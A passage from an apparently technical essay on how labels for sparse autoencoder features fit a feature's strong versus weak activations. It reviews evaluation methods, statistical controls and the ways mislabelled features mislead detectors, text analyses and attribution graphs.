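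*SAEExplainer* includes a human version of such a test. Annotators read a label and two semantically similar texts, one that strongly activates the feature and one that does not activate it, and choose which is more likely to activate the feature. To detect a core-tail mismatch, the activating text would have to come from the core in half of the pairs.

A researcher could also find hard negatives automatically by taking texts that activate a feature with a similar decoder direction. This would work at any scale, but absorption can make some of the negatives wrong. In the set-up of Chanin and colleagues' proof, a general feature and the feature that absorbs from it have decoder directions with a cosine of 0.71 when absorption is complete. That is very high for a space with thousands of dimensions, so the absorbing feature is a likely source of negatives. A text containing "short" would then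 count as a negative for "starts with S", although the label fits it. The cutoff would have to rise to keep false positives at 5 percent, which would lower the label's recall on both bands. Reporting recall against random negatives as well would help reveal this problem.

The test should use the same pool of negatives for both labels, with half resembling the core and half resembling the tail. If each label had its own pool, a difference in recall might only mean that one pool was harder.

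### Finding the intruder without a label

Labels introduce errors, so it is useful to also run a test that doesn't need them. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* adapts a game from research on topic models. The reader sees five excerpts of 32 tokens each and has to pick out the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four do activate it, all from the same decile of its activations. The intruder activates other features instead. Markers highlight the activating tokens in the four real examples and about the same number of random tokens in the intruder. Random guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time.

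The test covered SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. On 56 features, human readers found the intruder 65 percent of the time, and 78 percent of the time for the highest deciles. Accuracy was over 80 percent on a third of the features and under 30 percent on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones, so a language model can replace human readers in this test, though people usually did somewhat better.

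Accuracy at finding the intruder was up to 20 percent higher in the top activation decile than in the lowest. Even in the lowest decile, it was clearly above chance, and it exceeded 75 percent for the most interpretable features. Weak activations of the same feature therefore tend to share something recognisable, which pure noise would not produce. If no core label works for a feature but readers can still find the intruder among its core examples, the problem is with the labels.

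A second version of the test compares activation strengths directly. All five excerpts activate the feature, but the intruder comes from a different decile. When the majority came from the stronger decile, Llama 3.1 70B did little better than chance if the two deciles were close together and better if they were far apart. It found the intruder 51 percent of the time when the intruder came from the lowest decile and the other four texts came from the highest. When the majority came from a low decile, it essentially never beat chance, and it found a strong intruder among weak texts only about 13 percent of the time.

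If features marked a concept as present or absent, accuracy should stay at chance throughout. If activation measured the degree of one concept, accuracy should rise with the distance between deciles, whichever group was in the majority. The results fit neither prediction well.

The asymmetry can help detect core-tail mismatches, although the designers do not use it that way. When a feature narrows, its four strong examples share a special case, so a weaker example stands out among them. A strong example does not stand out among four weaker ones, because it is a clear instance of the broader concept they share. A reader looking for the text that fits least well will avoid it, which could explain a score below chance. Noise in the weak activations would produce the same pattern. Shift would not, because the four weaker examples would share a concept that the strong one lacks, so the reader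 should find it more often than chance.

On average, then, these SAEs' features look more like cases of narrowing or noise than of shift. Individual features could still show shift, and a test that groups activations by decile may miss it. If only the top 0.1 percent of activations were atypical, they would make up 1 percent of the top decile and almost never appear as the intruder.

To test a single feature, a researcher could draw the majority from the core and the intruder from the top 1 percent. In 40 such trials, guessing would produce 13 or more correct answers about 4 percent of the time. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the original version of the test to a model of protein structure and gives a rough idea of how many trials are practical. It ran six trials per populated decile, or 24 to 54 per feature, and counted a feature as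 interpretable if accuracy was at least 50 percent. Even with 24 trials, guessing would reach that accuracy less than once in a thousand attempts. But six trials are far too few to compare deciles, since the standard error at 50 percent accuracy is about 20 percentage points.

A method that takes less compute replaces the reader with a small embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, and checks whether a new example lies closer to one group of texts than to another. For most pairs of deciles, the results were close to chance (0.5). Comparisons involving the top decile reached 0.64 to 0.70, so the strongest examples seem to differ somewhat in general content. But this method treats the two groups alike, so it loses the asymmetry that helps separate shift from narrowing. It is also not very sensitive to which token activates the feature.

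### Writing new texts that resemble the old ones

The tests so far use texts on which the feature is already known to fire or stay silent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests whether the feature also fires on new texts of the same kind. For each feature, the researchers collected the ten strongest activating excerpts from 2 million tokens, plus five more sampled with weights based on activation. GPT-4.1-mini read these 15 excerpts and wrote ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

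The language model received no label. In early trials, adding an automatic label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were too general.

The main experiment used an SAE with about a million features, trained on the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Each sensitivity score came from only ten texts, so some of the 82 features may have scored low by chance. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would score 0.5 or below by chance, but almost none would score 0.2 or below, so the 23 are hard to explain by chance.

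A low score could also mean that the generated texts were poor imitations. To check, human judges compared texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing each text's source. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, the judges called 79 percent indistinguishable from the real examples, and only one seemed unrelated. They called 83 percent of genuine activating texts indistinguishable.

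Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million. Absorption could explain part of this drop, since it is more frequent in larger SAEs.

These averages exclude features with fewer than 15 activating excerpts, and features that often stopped firing when an excerpt was cut to the ten tokens on either side of the activating one. Together, these filters removed 51 percent of features in the smaller SAEs and 79 percent in the largest, so rare features and those that depend on long contexts are mostly missing.

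The test is weak evidence about a core-tail mismatch because two thirds of the examples come from the very top and the score doesn't measure how strongly the feature fires. A severely narrowed feature could still have perfect sensitivity to its own special case. The test would be more useful if it were run once per band and recorded activation strength. If texts modelled on core examples activate the feature at core strength, the core has a recognisable cause, even if nobody has put it into words. If they rarely activate it, the core may be noise, or the language model may have imitated the wrong property. Texts built to maximise the feature can also help show what drives it, but they do not belong in either band.

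### Checking that the scores depend on the labels

A scoring model can do well without using the label, as Chen's rule based on the central token did. Chen therefore proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence about a label. The score must be higher than that of the best rule that ignores the label, and it must fall to that rule's score or lower when the label is replaced with another feature's label.

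Cutting excerpts at random positions removes the clue from the central token. On such excerpts, a commercial decision model predicted the activations of 49 features with an average correlation of 0.331 using the right labels, compared with 0.013 using shuffled labels and 0.015 for the best rule based on position. The model's predictions therefore clearly depended on the labels. In contrast, a small scoring model that Chen trained on the usual centred excerpts lost 63 percent of its score on the randomly cut ones.

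Markers around the activating tokens can also reveal the answer. For a rule that reads only the markers, Chen proves that

accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + D)

where accuracy gives equal weight to active and inactive texts, and D is the largest possible difference between the two groups in the probability of any set of marker patterns. If markers follow the same distribution in both groups, D is zero and such a rule can only guess. Leaving out the markers achieves the same thing more simply, but the scoring model then has to judge the whole excerpt.

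The core-tail test needs one more control, because even two labels from the same activation band will differ a little. Randomly splitting the core in half, labelling each half and testing each label on the other half measures the gap that sampling and labelling produce on their own. The gap between core and tail should be clearly larger than that. Strong and weak activations may also differ in the length, source or position of their texts, which could contribute to the core-tail gap.

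### Comparing with partly random SAEs

A good interpretability score does not guarantee that an SAE has found anything meaningful in the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. For each of 200 features per SAE, they wrote a label from up to 15 top examples, then scored the label on 50 texts that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 random texts. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

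This comparison is less damning than it sounds, because the high score comes from the mildest restriction. That restriction keeps each decoder direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point and leaves the encoder free to learn. A direction at that limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to the starting point, which is high in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The encoder also determines which texts activate a feature, so labels based on those texts can be good even if the decoder is poor.

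Freezing the encoder at random values is the more relevant control for a core-tail test because it fixes the direction that ranks the inputs, so training could adjust only the threshold and the decoder. About 30 percent of these features still had labels scoring above 0.7. So a short label describes the activations of a fair number of random directions, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues found for top examples in BERT.

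Running the two-label test on an SAE whose directions were not learned would show how often the test reports shift or narrowing for such directions. If the rates were the same in a trained SAE, its mismatches might come from the model's geometry and the corpus rather than from anything the SAE had learned, though they would still make the labels wrong.

For features of CLIP, a model of images and text, Korznikov and colleagues also displayed images from the 100th, 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles of activation. In two of four layers, some trained features showed clearer concepts than random ones. In the other two, many trained features were ambiguous on closer inspection.

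### How much the procedure affects the score

Differences between labelling procedures can be larger than the effects a researcher wants to measure. Van der Ben and colleagues divided the variation in scores among five sources, and the table gives their estimates for detection scores. The five shares add up to 100 percent for each model, so they exclude lasting differences between features.

| Source of variation | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
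|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 60% | 46% |
| Random draw of examples | 20% | 17% |
| Model that writes the label | 11% | 9% |
| Wording of the label | 8% | 13% |
| Type of SAE | 1% | 15% |

These are rough estimates from at most 267 features per condition. Some of the variation between corpora may be real, since a feature can behave differently on encyclopedia articles and computer code, but that doesn't explain the variation between random draws. Each draw took ten texts from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly, so scores varied even among samples of the tail.

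For one feature, five draws produced nearly identical labels, but their scores for predicting activation strength ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. The test texts must have caused most of that difference, so a researcher has to repeat the scoring on fresh texts as well as write several labels.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many repeats are necessary. If R is the share of variation in single scores that comes from stable differences between features, the corresponding share for an average of k independent draws is

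Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Van der Ben and colleagues report detection figures of 0.18 for the smaller model and 0.07 for the larger. At those figures, reaching their minimum of 0.5 would take 5 draws for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. Reaching 0.75, which they count as good, would take 14 and 40. Each draw had ten activating texts, so a single larger test set should work about as well as several small ones.

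### How many texts the tail needs

The tail is the hardest band to fill. If a researcher wants 20 tail texts for labelling and 50 for testing, and the tail is the top 1 percent of activations, the feature has to fire 7,000 times to supply those 70 texts. That takes about 5.4 million tokens for a feature that fires once in 768 tokens, and 700 million for one that fires once in 100,000. Removing duplicates would raise these numbers.

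Using a fixed number of top examples for a rare feature can leave too few texts for a precise test. A list of 20 has to supply both sets, which leaves only ten texts for testing. If a core label matches three of ten tail texts, its recall is 0.30, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.65. With 50 texts, the same recall has an interval from about 0.18 to 0.45, well below the 0.85 expected under narrowing. A fixed number of examples also covers a more extreme band as the corpus grows, so results from corpora of different sizes are not comparable.

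With 100 inactive texts, the 5 percent cutoff depends on only five of them. Using 400 would reduce the standard error of the false-positive rate from about 2.2 percentage points to 1.1.

Many features will fail these requirements on a small sample. On 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from a general corpus, van der Ben and colleagues found that 258 features of the smaller model fired at least once, but only 143 had ten activating texts. Only 190 fired in each of four corpora. The features that fail are not a random sample, so estimates of how common mismatches are apply only to features that fire often enough to test.

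The choice of corpus depends on what the label is for. The SAE's own training data suit a general description of the feature, but someone who plans to use the feature on medical records should test it there. The bands need new cutoffs in each corpus, because an activation in the top 1 percent of one may be ordinary in another. Repeating the test on a second general corpus helps show whether a result is due to the feature or to the sample.

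### Testing thousands of features

Even a sound test produces many false alarms when applied to a whole SAE. Suppose 1 percent of 16,384 features have shift, and the test detects 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag about 131 features correctly and 811 wrongly, so 86 percent of the flagged features would be false alarms.

The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false cases among those reported. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values of all m features from smallest to largest and finding the largest k for which

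p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq / m

where q is the acceptable rate. It then reports the first k features. To report about 130 of 16,384 features at a rate of 10 percent, the p-values would have to be below roughly 0.0008. So testing a whole SAE takes more texts per feature than testing one feature does, and p-values near 0.04, such as the one for 13 correct answers in 40 intruder trials, would not be enough.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses Model-X knockoffs to find features that help predict the answer to a task. Each feature gets an artificial copy that has the same statistical relations with the other features but no connection of its own to the answer. The method selects features that are sufficiently more useful than their copies, which does not test for a core-tail mismatch. To keep the calculation manageable, it first narrows the set to the features with the highest average activation.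 In a search for mismatches, that step would exclude many rare features and could favour those with massive activations, so the resulting mismatch rate would not apply to the SAE as a whole.

Features with the largest apparent mismatch will tend to look less extreme when retested, because picking the largest scores favours features whose scores were inflated by chance. For three of the four scores that van der Ben and colleagues examined, the 10 or 20 best features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as random selections would. A researcher who reports striking cases of shift should therefore measure recall on texts that weren't used to find those cases.

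## How a misleading label affects work that relies on it

People rely on a feature's label when they decide which texts to flag, which concepts to count, or what a model is doing on a particular prompt. The label often comes from the feature's strongest activations, but most of the activations these people deal with are weaker.

### Failures among public features

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, a January 2026 study, repeated parts of Templeton and colleagues' work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features at each of the model's 32 layers. It reproduced the basic results. A feature for mentions of coffee activated more strongly on sentences closer to that subject, and steering with it turned a paragraph about cocktails into one about coffee.

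The researchers then looked for labels that fail. They picked their examples by hand, so the study gives no failure rate.

| Label | What the study found | Core-tail mismatch? |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change and its impacts | Fires on 96.67 percent of tokens | Possibly |
| Weight loss and body shaping | Peaks at 100.5, and only on the start-of-text token | Yes, for a technical reason |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Also fires strongly on exposure in photography | No |
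| References to coffee | Also fires on "coffin" | Unclear |
| References to coffee (three features in different layers) | The features respond differently to the same text | No |

Climate change cannot be the subject of 96.67 percent of ordinary text, so the first label is wrong for nearly everything that activates the feature. The label may fit the strongest activations, but the study does not sort this feature's activations by strength, so even that is uncertain. Sun and colleagues found that features that fire this often can reflect something like a token's position.

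The weight-loss feature has a tail unrelated to its label. Massive activations are the likely cause, since Delisle and Tan found them mainly at the first position in this model. The label may still be right for ordinary text, and steering with the feature did produce text that matched it. The start-of-text token can also distort the core, because it occurs in every text. In excerpts of 256 tokens, a feature that otherwise fires on one token in 768 would have three start-of-text activations for every ordinary one.

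The exposure label missed some strong activations, so a wider selection of strong examples could have corrected it. The coffee feature seems to respond to the token "coff". "Coffee" is much more common than "coffin", so it would dominate a sample from any activation band, and the study doesn't show that "coffin" activates the feature more weakly.

Some other problems concern steering. Adding a tennis feature at a strength of 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only at a strength of 2. The researchers conclude that predicting a feature's effect on the output matters more than knowing what it represents. That conclusion is of little use for a detector, which reads activations without changing them.

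### Detectors that miss cases or raise false alarms

Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 customer complaints. The 900 polite ones have activations between 1 and 3, and the 100 furious ones have activations between 6 and 10. Someone who reads the top examples and sets a detection threshold of 5 will find that the detector catches all of those examples, but it misses 90 percent of the complaints.

With shift, the same procedure also causes false alarms. For the invented apology feature, a threshold based on the top examples would flag corrupted pages that repeat "sorry" and miss most real apologies. Lowering the threshold to zero would catch the real apologies but still flag the corrupted pages. For a feature like the one for climate change, a threshold of zero would flag almost every text.

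Many detectors score a text by its highest activation, which makes the start-of-text token especially risky to include. Nothing comes before this token, so its activation is always the same. A weight-loss detector that included it would score every text 100.5, and would therefore flag either all texts or none.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, took more care over labels. For each feature, they grouped documents by its highest activation, with a separate group for documents where it was inactive. A language model wrote a label from examples across the groups, then used the label to predict which group other documents belonged to. The label's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and real groups, and the strictest detectors used only features whose labels scored above 0.7.

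This is much better than scoring on top examples, but a label that fits only the tail could still pass. Suppose there are m groups of equal size, and the label identifies the strongest group perfectly but cannot distinguish the others. The correlation is then

r = √(3 / (m + 1))

This is 0.71 with five groups, just above the cutoff, and 0.52 with ten. Reporting the label's accuracy on documents from each group separately would reveal the problem.

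Removing poorly labelled features can also make a detector worse. On one test set unlike the training data, a detector built on unmodified public SAEs caught 82 percent of AI-written texts at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. With only the well-labelled features, it caught 61 percent. When Dugan and colleagues first trained the SAEs further on the kind of text the detector would classify, it caught 89 percent with or without the poorly labelled features.

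### Counting every activation as the concept

Social scientists can use features to find out what a collection of texts contains. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) describes a framework for this, with examples such as experiments in which people answer open-ended questions. The framework represents each answer as about 10,000 entries, one per feature. An entry is 1 if the feature fires on any token in the answer and 0 otherwise. A statistical procedure selects features that are present more often in one group of people than in another, while limiting the chance of more than a chosen number of false discoveries. A language model then labels the selected features using texts from the same dataset.

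Carlson discards the size of each activation because it is "not a well-understood or highly interpretable quantitative property". This gives every entry the same simple meaning and prevents one extreme activation from dominating an average. A feature that fires in every answer, such as the one for climate change, becomes a column of ones, so it cannot produce a false difference between groups.

The drawback is that a barely active feature counts as much as a strongly active one. The method also misses differences in degree. If everyone in two groups mentions prices, but one group writes about little else, the entries for a price feature are the same in both groups.

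A core-tail mismatch can make a correct statistical result misleading. Carlson's test counts every activation, but the label comes from texts where the feature activates strongly. In a hypothetical experiment, each group has 200 people, and one group has read a forecast about inflation.

| Answers that activate the feature | Read the forecast | Did not read it |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly, about hyperinflation | 10 | 10 |
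| Weakly, about prices in general | 70 | 40 |
| Total counted as present | 80 | 50 |

The feature is present more often among people who read the forecast. But a reader relying on a label based on the strong activations would wrongly conclude that the forecast made people write more about hyperinflation. The statistical guarantee covers the difference in how often the feature is present, not the accuracy of the label.

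Longer answers can create a similar error. A feature that fires at random on one token in 768 will fire at least once in about 6 percent of 50-token answers and 12 percent of 100-token answers. If a treatment makes people write more, the feature will tend to appear in more of their answers, which may look like a finding about the concept in its label.

The size of the overcount depends on the feature. Arabic script made up 81 percent of the tokens that activated Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature, so counting every activation as Arabic would overstate the number of correct detections by 23 percent. If climate change were the subject of 1 percent of tokens, the climate feature would overcount it almost a hundredfold. Researchers could repeat the count with a higher threshold, such as each feature's median non-zero activation. If a difference between groups disappears, it came mainly from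 weak activations, and researchers should check the label against those activations.

### Misreading a step in a model's computation

An attribution graph maps how a model reached its output on one prompt. It shows the active features and estimates how much each one affects the others. Many graphs use transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing a state. Researchers use the features' labels to interpret the graph, so a label based on a feature's strongest activations can mislead them if the feature is only weakly active on the prompt.

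Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, also fires weakly on other tourist attractions. If it appeared in a graph for a prompt about sightseeing in Prague, a reader might conclude that the model had represented San Francisco, when it had only represented a landmark. Hiding weak activations would avoid this mistake but could remove a real step from the graph.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) automated the reading of these graphs. A language model describes each feature based on five texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses, then groups features with related descriptions. For 97 of 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method found a group for the intermediate place (Texas in this example). Removing the group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling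 the group's activation made that answer more likely.

Those interventions start from the features' actual strength on the prompt, so they are good evidence that the group affects the model's output there. They are weaker evidence that the group's label is right, because removing features for southern states in general might also make "Austin" less likely.

In another graph, the model continues the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features with river-related labels were active, although the prompt does not mention water. Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead, and its longer continuation was indeed "Fork of the Flathead River". This is plausible, but if the features were only weakly active, they might represent place names or routes instead. Comparing each activation with the feature's usual range would help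 decide between these explanations.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups features by how they respond to a small set of new prompts about the relevant concepts. These prompts test the features in conditions closer to the original prompt than a list of top examples does.

A May 2026 forum post, *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, points out that published attribution graphs do not show scores for their labels. It describes a feature that was labeled, based on its top five examples, as referring to the online marketplace Redbubble. The top three examples were about Redbubble, but the fourth resembled a honey seller's FAQ page, the seventh was a software release note, and the eighth was about an Indian bandit. This shows that even a feature's highest-ranked examples can lack a common concept.

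### How "reasoning" features lost their label

Several research groups had compared worked solutions with other text to look for features that represent reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested such features on new inputs.

The initial candidates for the label "reasoning" were the 100 features whose highest activations differed most between worked solutions and ordinary web text, selected separately for each combination of model, layer and dataset.

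Next, they found the tokens that activated each candidate most strongly and inserted a few of them into the web text. In the main experiments, this measurably raised the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the candidates. The test was fairly lenient, since an increase of 0.2 standard deviations was enough and only the most effective insertion method counted.

For the remaining candidates, a language model proposed what each feature might detect instead and wrote two kinds of counterexample. Text with the proposed pattern but no reasoning counted if it activated the feature above half of the feature's maximum activation. A paraphrase of a strongly activating solution counted if its activation stayed below 5 percent of that maximum.

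The language model then revised the label based on the results. Many features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". None of the 248 features tested this way kept the label "reasoning", nor did any of another 117 in three other models.

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might favour such phrases. They represent a worked solution as a fixed cue of strength a plus varied content of strength b, spread evenly over n directions. With a sparsity penalty λ, the expected share of the varied content's squared length that survives is at most

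√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

The penalty removes many small components more readily than one large one. If a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.5, the cue keeps 75 percent of its strength for any n, while the bound on the varied content falls from 48 percent for 16 directions to 0.3 percent for 144.

Paraphrases of the strongest examples could stop the features from activating even though the reasoning was still there, so the label "reasoning" was wrong for the tail as well as the core. The correction therefore does not reveal a core-tail mismatch. The test is also hard to pass, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. Running well-understood features, such as the one for coffee, through the same search would show how often a good label passes.

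### What a label should record

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, records the model, the SAE and the feature number for each label, and checks the label against the strongest activations. This identifies the feature but does not show whether the label fits the feature's ordinary activations. A fuller record for the invented apology feature might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
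|---|---|
| Feature | Model, layer, SAE and feature number |
| Corpus | 10 million tokens of general web text, without start-of-text activations |
| Frequency | Fires on one token in 768 |
| Core | 10th to 90th percentile, activations from 0.2 to 2.5 |
| Core label | Apologies in letters and messages |
| Tail | Top 1 percent, activations above 6 |
| Tail label | Corrupted pages that repeat "sorry" |
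| Core label's recall | 0.85 on the core, 0.30 on the tail |
| Tail label's recall | 0.10 on the core, 0.95 on the tail |
| False-positive rate | 5 percent for both labels |

If one description fits both bands, the record needs only one label, but it should still include a score for each band. If the core has no recognisable concept, the record should include that fact, because readers will otherwise assume that the tail label covers the core too.

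Automatic scores do not replace reading the examples. Kim and colleagues compared experts' judgements with a rule based only on automatic measures. Among the features in their reference set that had no coherent pattern, the rule classified 58 percent as well explained. One expert also found a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta" but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. The expert noticed this exception only by comparing the two features, so known exceptions belong in the record too.

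The activation values at the edges of each band matter most to someone using the feature on a new text. If the apology feature has an activation of 1.2 in an attribution graph, the record shows that the core label applies. An activation of 4 falls between the bands, where neither label has been tested.
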